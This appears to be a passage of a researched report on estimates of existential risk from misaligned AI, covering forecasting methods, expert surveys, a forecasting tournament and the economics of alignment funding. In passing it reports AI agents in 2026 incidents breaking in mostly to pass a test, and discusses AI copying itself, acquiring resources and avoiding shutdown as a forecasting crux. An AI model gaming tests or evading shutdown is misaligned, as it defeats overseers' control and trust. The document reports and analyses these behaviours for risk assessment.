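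However, nobody can count how often civilisations solve alignment the way a business can count how many people complete each step. Jefftk admitted that it is hard to imagine a surprising series of events and then update as much as one would if they happened. He also wanted more examples before deciding whether the method helps people in general.

The fallacy is a good reason to distrust a very low figure produced by multiplying many middling probabilities, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is high. Someone who suspects the problem can redo the calculation with fewer steps, as Carlsmith did, and then redo it with survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. If the answers differ greatly, the final number depends mostly on how the question was framed.

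### An estimate of 2.6%

In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog says he thinks they are far too confident of disaster. His own estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI is 2.6%. Harms's long reply lists the five things that the reviewer thinks might prevent a catastrophe. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly.

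| What might prevent a catastrophe | Probability that it does, if everything above it fails | Probability of catastrophe that remains |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| RLHF aligns them well enough by default | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch AI systems behaving dangerously, shut them down and ban them | 60% | 3.2% |
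| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The reviewer calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he thinks that running a 2.6% risk is insane and encourages readers to work on alignment. The 2.6% doesn't include the risk of people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, which he puts at a further 8%.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he had avoided it, because each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. He also noted that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities. He thought Trump's case was different because a candidate who had passed the first three stages would probably pass the rest, whereas a world with misaligned AI might still avoid disaster.

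Harms replies that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. The reviewer had defended his figures partly by taking "the outside view" of each step, which means judging it by general considerations, such as how much experts disagree, rather than its details. Harms shows how this can go wrong with an example in which it exaggerates the danger. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each one. Someone with no particular knowledge of 2093 might feel that a 99% chance of survival was reasonable for that year. If they gave every year the same figure, they would get a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone within the century.

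This criticism seems most serious for the two alignment stages. If RLHF failed to align a superintelligent system, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, and perhaps that developers had been careless. Both problems would make better methods less likely to succeed and people less likely to respond well to warnings. Yet the reviewer gives better methods the same 70% chance of success he gave RLHF. If he lowered the figure for better methods to 40%, and the chance of an effective shutdown from 60% to 40%, his total would rise to 7.8%.

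Harms also thinks that 70% is much too high for RLHF, because people can approve of the wrong things. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, he argues, it would have learned to defend slavery. He thinks present models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. In response, the reviewer agreed that earlier models had been "not agentic" more than nice. But a reader pointed out that the reviewer had probably used "RLHF" to mean present alignment methods in general, and Harms added a note conceding that, if so, much of his criticism might not apply.

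The reviewer's 10% for the first stage covers the very distant future and includes the possibility of a global ban on superintelligent AI. Harms objects to lowering the probability of doom on the grounds that people might stop, since the warning is meant to get them to stop. Leaving out this stage raises the total only to 2.9%. But the shutdown stage also relies on people stopping, and leaving out both raises the total to 7.2%. The higher figure is more useful to somebody deciding whether to support a ban, because that decision could affect whether those stages succeed.

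The incidents of 2026 provide a little evidence about the reviewer's 60% estimate for a shutdown. Companies paused some of their work in response, but no government banned anything. The incidents were also much less alarming than a failed attempt to take over the world, which might provoke a stronger response.

Harms has good reasons to call 2.6% too low, but he doesn't show that catastrophe is nearly certain, and he doesn't claim that a short book should make anyone as pessimistic as he is. Most plausible corrections to the reviewer's numbers would produce a risk of several percent or more, and only further optimistic assumptions would make it negligible.

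### Multiplying the ways of failing to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a similar structure. It starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four main ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

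The paper treats these as layers of protection, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. A catastrophe happens only if it gets through every layer, so:

P(catastrophe) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Reaching a negligible risk this way therefore requires being very optimistic about all four. If only alignment has a 90% chance and the others have 50% each, the risk is still 1.25%.

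Svarc writes in *Defending Alignment* that the paper argues against strong optimism about all four stories, because each faces its own difficulties. That would be a reason to doubt each story, but it doesn't mean that they fail independently. Intense competition between countries could prevent a ban, leave less time for alignment and make companies neglect oversight. Multiplying four separate estimates of failure without allowing for this would give too low a probability of catastrophe.

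The results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's either. *AI Survival Stories* considers the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith considers the period to 2070. It also counts near-extinction, or people losing the ability to control their own future, as the destruction of humanity.

Svarc thinks Cappelen and his co-authors make a weak case against the alignment story. They argue that companies will build AI workers with long-term goals that favour some people over others, and that these systems will come into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that countries also plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with other people, but this alone is a poor reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Someone who expected that would need to explain how it would happen, for instance by pointing to nuclear weapons and the kind of people likely to control them.

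He also questions the evidence that current training methods are inadequate. The paper cites a study of goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues, but they deliberately constructed many of their examples to show the problem, so the study is weak evidence of how common it is. In one example, a model that was supposed to ask for missing values in a calculation still asked the user a question when none were missing. The paper also cites DeepMind's list of alignment failures, but half of them are older than RLHF, the method the paper is criticising.

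In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues defended three of their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with those of humans. Svarc's point about countries is still a good one, since a conflict of goals can end in a bargain or a stalemate. But he only aims to show that the original paper hasn't given strong reasons to doubt alignment, and he doesn't predict what AI systems will want. If his criticism persuaded someone to raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 80% while leaving the other three layers at 50%, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%.

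### Medians and means

All these calculations use a single number for each premise, although the people who choose the numbers are usually very unsure of them. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an online essay by Froolow, instead gives each premise a distribution, which is a range of possible values with a weight for each. This can change the apparent size of the risk, depending on how the result is summarised.

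Suppose a catastrophe requires four premises to be true. Someone thinks a perfectly informed forecaster would give each premise a probability of either 10% or 90%, and considers the two probabilities equally likely. They also think the premises are independent.

| Premises that the informed forecaster would put at 90% | Chance of this | Risk of catastrophe in that case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |
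| One | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 66% |

The median risk is 0.81%, with half of the possibilities at or above it and half at or below it. The mean, which weights each case by its likelihood, is 6.25%. The mean is higher because the risk in the worst case is very high, while the risk in the best case can't fall below zero. Multiplying several uncertain numbers often produces this lopsided pattern.

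For most decisions, the mean is the right figure. Suppose there were 1,600 planets that matched the proportions in the table. About 100 of them, or 6.25%, would suffer a catastrophe. About 66 of those catastrophes would occur on the 100 planets where all four premises were highly likely. People who didn't know which kind of planet they lived on would face a 6.25% risk, even though an informed forecaster would tell most of them that their risk was below 1%.

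Replacing single numbers with distributions doesn't by itself change the mean. In the example, using 50% for each premise also gives 6.25%. But the mean changes if the premises' probabilities tend to be high or low together. In the extreme case, where the informed forecaster would give all four premises 90% or all four 10%, the mean rises to 33%. A distribution is also useful because it shows how much the estimate could change with more information. Finding out that just one premise was at 10% would bring the total down from 6.25% to 1.25%.

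The median better describes what a typical forecaster believes, and a few wild answers hardly affect it. If four people put the risk at 1% and a fifth puts it at 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8.8%. Someone with good reason to think the fifth person is badly informed can give that answer less weight. With a weight of 5%, for example, the combined estimate is just under 3%. The median would still be 1% whether the fifth person had said 2% or 99%, and however much they knew about the subject.

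## The probabilities that critics and expert panels give

Many people who study AI risk have given a single probability for it instead of estimating each step as Carlsmith did. Their estimates range from about one in a million to near-certainty, but they don't all refer to the same risk. One person may mean human extinction this century, another a takeover that leaves people alive, and a third the risk that would remain if nobody did any more safety work.

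### Estimates from individual critics

In an endnote to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the probability of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%. The figure is low partly because he doubted that very advanced AI would arrive by 2100. He gave 30% to faster-than-exponential economic growth, which would probably require such AI. Adding the takeover cases makes 33%, so his estimate of the risk if such AI does arrive was about 9%:

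0.03 ÷ 0.33 = 0.09

Someone who accepted the 9% but thought very advanced AI was 80% likely by 2100 would put the total risk at about 7%.

In a 2025 online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gave 1% to 40% as an example. He was describing a position he shares with several researchers who are more worried than he is. His own range for existential risk from AI was 1% to 10%, depending on what exactly the term covers. His 2022 figure for takeover falls inside that range, so the 2025 comments don't show a large revision.

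Rohin Shah gave his best-known estimate in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He guessed a 90% chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) did nothing more to prevent it. He was considering only AI systems with unintended goals, not other existential risks from AI. A reader later complained that people had also quoted the 90% as the chance that AI would be "safe" or that things would "go well", which are much broader claims. Shah agreed that the narrow version was the best one and added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

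Rohin Shah's estimate also depended on gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff was discontinuous, though he was far less sure of this number. For the total risk to be 10%, a discontinuous takeoff could be at most about 14% likely (0.1 ÷ 0.7), even if gradual progress carried no risk.

Adam Gleave spoke to the same interviewers three weeks later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as MIRI thinks, in which case there was probably nothing anyone could do. He gave another 20% to 30% to the possibility that developers would solve the problem anyway unless they were extremely careless. In the remaining cases, safety work might make a difference. He also thought that advanced AI had a 60% to 70% chance of posing a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts, and that those efforts might reduce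 this to 30% or 40%. The 60% to 70% is the chance of a significant risk, not of doom, and Gleave said in the same interview that he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even without a safety community.

In these interviews, Paul Christiano estimated an expected loss rather than a probability. According to Shah's summary, he thought AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. A 10% loss could mean a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20% chance of losing half of it.

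Christiano argued that few problems can each remove a tenth of the future's value, because 44 independent problems of that size would leave only 1% of it. A commenter objected that the cases holding most of the future's value aren't necessarily the likely ones. If someone falls from a 90-storey building, nearly all of their remaining expected value is in the cases where a net happens to catch them, but that doesn't make a net likely.

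### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

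The survey asked four questions about outcomes this bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts reports that 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to have good results than bad ones, and that nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

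The wording of the question affected the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a median of 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than AI causing it in any way. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the results suggest that naming a particular danger can double the typical answer.

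Questions about timing produced an even larger difference. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Anyone using the survey to estimate risk by 2100 has to choose between them.

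People who worry about AI might also be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but people within each group could still differ. Suppose 30% of all researchers would give at least a 10% chance of extinction, and these researchers are twice as likely to respond as the rest. They would then make up 46% of the answers:

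(0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.46

The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

An extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before it began, audience members gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

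In September 2026, AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results of a survey it carried out in 2024. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2024 responses don't reflect the break-ins of 2026 or the rapid progress that preceded them.

AI models give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. This is weak additional evidence because the models were trained on human writing that includes many of the estimates in this debate.

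### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, took a different approach. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated various risks to humanity. It paid them to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), give the medians for AI:

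| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

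Good forecasters don't always give low numbers. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The group chose its members mainly for their accuracy and the quality of their comments. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than sixtyfold.

### The adversarial collaboration

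In April and May 2023, the Institute brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed. Half were "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The other half were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

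For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views during the call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
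|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (initial forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
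| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of the small change in the first two rows came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection and four lowered them.

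Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The disagreement also didn't come mainly from different expectations for the next few years. The participants looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

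The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The 2026 break-ins are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023. But the agents broke in mostly to pass a test, so a sceptic could reasonably wait for clearer evidence of power-seeking.

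Longer-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Nearly everyone thought that AI would surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond human ability in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are largely the premises that partial objections dispute. The groups' estimates for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. The sceptics expected much of the danger to come after 2100.

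The organisers also found differences that had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030, so some of the estimates may partly reflect the views of the people around them.

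One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that concerned participants relied on theory because they were predicting a break with the past, while sceptics could point to the historical record. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but thought the concerned participants should still worry that the sceptics weren't persuaded. This reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. This is a fair reply, because the first reader explained why the concerned participants used such arguments but didn't show that the arguments are reliable.

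A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the study is more useful for understanding why people disagree than how many do, and the two medians can't show what experts as a whole believe.

### Forecasters' record on AI progress

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred.

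A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics competitions can still be right that extinction is unlikely. The sceptics in the collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of 0.12% would rise only to about 0.13%.

The sceptics' expectation of slow change afterwards matters more. The median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. If that happened before 2100, much of the 30% risk they spread over a thousand years might fall within this century. Not all outcomes in that 30% are existential catastrophes, but a sceptic whose low estimate depends on slow change would have to raise it substantially.

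The Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts about AI repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This is a forecast of how much AI will change society and doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

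The definition of the event can greatly change an estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, because something would still have to kill the survivors. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was 0.12% for an existential catastrophe but 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity, about eight times as high.

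The collaboration also defined existential catastrophe narrowly. Apart from extinction, it counted only a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If AI systems took permanent control but let billions of people live comfortably, Carlsmith would count this as disempowerment and probably as a catastrophe, but the collaboration wouldn't. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that AI takeover was more likely than the catastrophe defined in the question.

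The period an estimate covers matters just as much, because a 10% risk of extinction in a decade is a much more pessimistic estimate than 10% in a century. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%. The risk probably isn't constant, though, since it could be highest while people are first learning to control very capable systems.

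A single number can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. Suppose you know that one side has a star, but you haven't seen three of the others. Two people with this information might put the chance of rolling a star at 17% or 67%, depending on whether they count only the one side they know has a star or all four that could have one. CSET recommends reporting both values when ignorance is the main source of uncertainty, as it is with AI.

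Even allowing for these differences, estimates vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewing Carlsmith's report, put the risk of doom by 2070 at 65%, and Soares put it above 77%. In the adversarial collaboration, where everyone answered the same question, the final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 55%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so an estimate of a few percent would have been unusually high for a sceptic and unusually low for a concerned participant.

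## Whether a few percent justifies work on alignment

If the risk of catastrophe is 3%, there will probably be no catastrophe. Paying people to work on alignment may still make sense, depending on how much their work would reduce the risk and what else their time and the money could go toward.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The usual case for the work uses expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose there is a 3% chance that misaligned AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 240 million lives. If a billion dollars of alignment work removes a thousandth of the risk, it saves 240,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 each. At a risk of 0.1%, the same work saves 8,000 lives, at $125,000 each. In general:

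cost per life = cost ÷ (risk × share of the risk removed × number of people)

The table gives the cost per life for a billion dollars of work.

| Share of the risk removed | 3% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | $4,200 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | $42,000 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| One hundred-thousandth | $420,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |

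The value of alignment work depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on the size of the risk. Overestimating either by a factor of ten makes the work look ten times as cost-effective as it is. Forecasters have argued for years about the size of the risk, but nobody has a good way to measure how much of it a research project removes.

Whether a cost is low also depends on who is paying. US government agencies value a life saved by safety rules at roughly $10 million, so by their standard every figure in the table except the last is low. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 by buying malaria nets would find only the first figure competitive.

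These figures are averages over very different outcomes. A project that removes a thousandth of a 3% risk has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise saves nobody. They also depend on the assumption that a catastrophe kills everyone. A takeover that left people alive would mean fewer deaths, though it might still be a terrible loss.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US output per person of about $85,000.

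His model has a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. In the main case it starts at 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Each full year's output spent on safety halves the part that people can remove. If *g* is the total spending, measured in years of output, then:

remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*g*)

Jones counts only people already alive. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between zero and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third.

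These percentages are hard to reconcile with his own value of life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending removes only a third of the 1% risk, yet it exceeds the $100,000 that removing the entire risk is worth to each person. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's.

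If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. On these assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, so the difference between a 1% and a 3% risk determines whether to spend anything at all.

How well the spending works matters just as much. If spending a year's output removed 80% of the avoidable risk instead of half, spending would roughly break even at a 1% risk. In his main case, Jones also assumes that small budgets achieve little. The first billion dollars removes only about one part in 80,000 of the risk, compared with one part in 1,000 in the top row of the table above. He had no data for this part of the model, and Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't tell people exactly what the right number is.

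His estimate also covers more than misalignment. One of his worst cases is someone using AI to make a deadly virus, and much of the spending to prevent that would go to public health and security.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid even a risk of about 1%. But they assume that this spending would guarantee a good outcome, and nobody knows how to guarantee one. They conclude that underinvestment in alignment research is "colossal", but that follows only if the research would remove a good part of the risk.

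*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. This is a good reason not to treat the probability of misalignment as the probability of extinction. Carlsmith avoids this problem by giving separate probabilities for power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe.

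### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

A more modest argument is only about whether particular measures are worth their cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

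They list measures the US government could take, such as developing vaccines in advance, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, strengthening arms control and funding research on AI safety. They estimate that these measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, that reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

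Shulman and Thornley deliberately make the other assumptions unfavourable to their case. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit by 7% a year as though it all arrived after ten years:

181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The benefit is well above the cost, even counting only people in the United States. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions the paper describes as more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

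Leaving out distant generations is central to Shulman and Thornley's argument. Longtermists often say that extinction would be especially bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept such a policy, whereas governments already use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Shulman and Thornley rely on.

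Their estimate of what the measures would achieve is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything known about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim applies to the whole package, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for work on AI safety and governance. The benefits could come mainly from measures such as vaccine programmes, so the estimate doesn't show that alignment research is worthwhile.

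To justify its $10 billion on the same unfavourable assumptions, the AI work would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Ord estimates the risk from AI at about 1% per decade, so the work would have to remove about one part in 700 of that risk. If the risk were 0.1%, the work would have to remove one part in 65. Jones's main case implies that $10 billion would remove about one part in 8,000. So a reader who accepts Ord's figure still has to decide whether researchers can do considerably better than Jones assumes.

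### Three separate conclusions

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel separated three claims that are often confused. He accepted that society should spend more on alignment and that people well suited to the work had good reason to do it, but he doubted that it should come before every other cause. His later estimate of the risk, between 0.1% and 1%, fits this position. A risk of that size deserves attention, but it is too small and uncertain to settle whether alignment should come first.

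A researcher's decision depends on what they would add. Suppose 1,000 people working for ten years would together remove 1% of a 3% risk. They would save 2.4 million lives in expectation, or 2,400 each. An extra researcher usually achieves less than the average, because others have already taken the most promising projects. If they achieve a tenth as much, they save 240 lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 3%, they save eight, which is still a great deal for one career. But the number could be close to zero for someone with no talent for the subject, or for someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled.

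The case for more spending also depends on how much money the field already receives. Garfinkel thought in 2020 that it received far too little. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk that year. The field has since grown a lot. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and its running total rose by about $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

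Together these come to around $300 million, about six times the top of Ord's range, though some grants may appear in more than one funder's total. This leaves out Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which reported about $1 billion of grants across all causes in 2025 but doesn't publish every AI safety grant. Governments contribute much less. In February 2026, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that just over £27 million was available for alignment research, some of it from OpenAI and Microsoft.

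So Garfinkel's remark needs updating, but not reversing. Another million dollars probably does less good than it did in 2020, because more people are already looking for good projects to fund. But $300 million is only about 0.001% of America's annual output, so spending is still far below the levels in Jones's model.

Much of the money also depends on the success of the companies whose products cause the concern. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depended on AI companies going public. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One had got an estimate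 of 10% from an AI model and said their own guess would have been higher. Someone also suggested that the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

### What else the money could do

Thorstad objects to the claim that alignment comes first. He thinks that weaknesses in the argument about power-seeking make work on poverty, global health and climate change, or on the harm AI already does, relatively more attractive. He also thinks that the attention and money now going to existential risk need a correspondingly strong argument. His example is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that received more than $600 million for such work.

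The table of costs partly supports him. For a donor who can save a life for $5,000 through malaria nets, alignment work at a 3% risk is slightly better than nets if a billion dollars removes a thousandth of the risk, and about eight times worse if it removes a ten-thousandth. The evidence for nets comes from trials that counted deaths, but nobody can run a trial to show which row of the table is right for alignment. A cautious donor could therefore reasonably choose the nets even if they agreed with Carlsmith about the risk.

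Longtermists can answer that extinction would also prevent every future life, which makes alignment look far better than any health programme. But people who see no great loss in future generations never existing will reject this answer, and Shulman and Thornley's argument was designed not to rely on it.

Opportunity cost is a weaker objection to public spending and to individual careers. A government that pays for alignment research does not have to take the money from malaria nets, and it already funds many safety measures that cost millions of dollars per life saved. A machine learning specialist may have little to offer a malaria programme, and their realistic alternative is often a better-paid job making AI more capable.

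### Pascal's mugging

Some critics compare the expected-value argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment introduced by Yudkowsky and developed by Bostrom. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think his story is, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Since that would be foolish, something must be wrong with letting a huge reward make up for a tiny probability.

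A risk of a few percent isn't tiny in the way that the probabilities in Pascal's mugging are. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade, from the three causes they consider combined. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, a risk for which people already consider seat belts a reasonable precaution. The stakes in their calculation are also limited, because it counts only people who are alive or soon will be, whereas the stranger in Pascal's mugging can always raise his offer.

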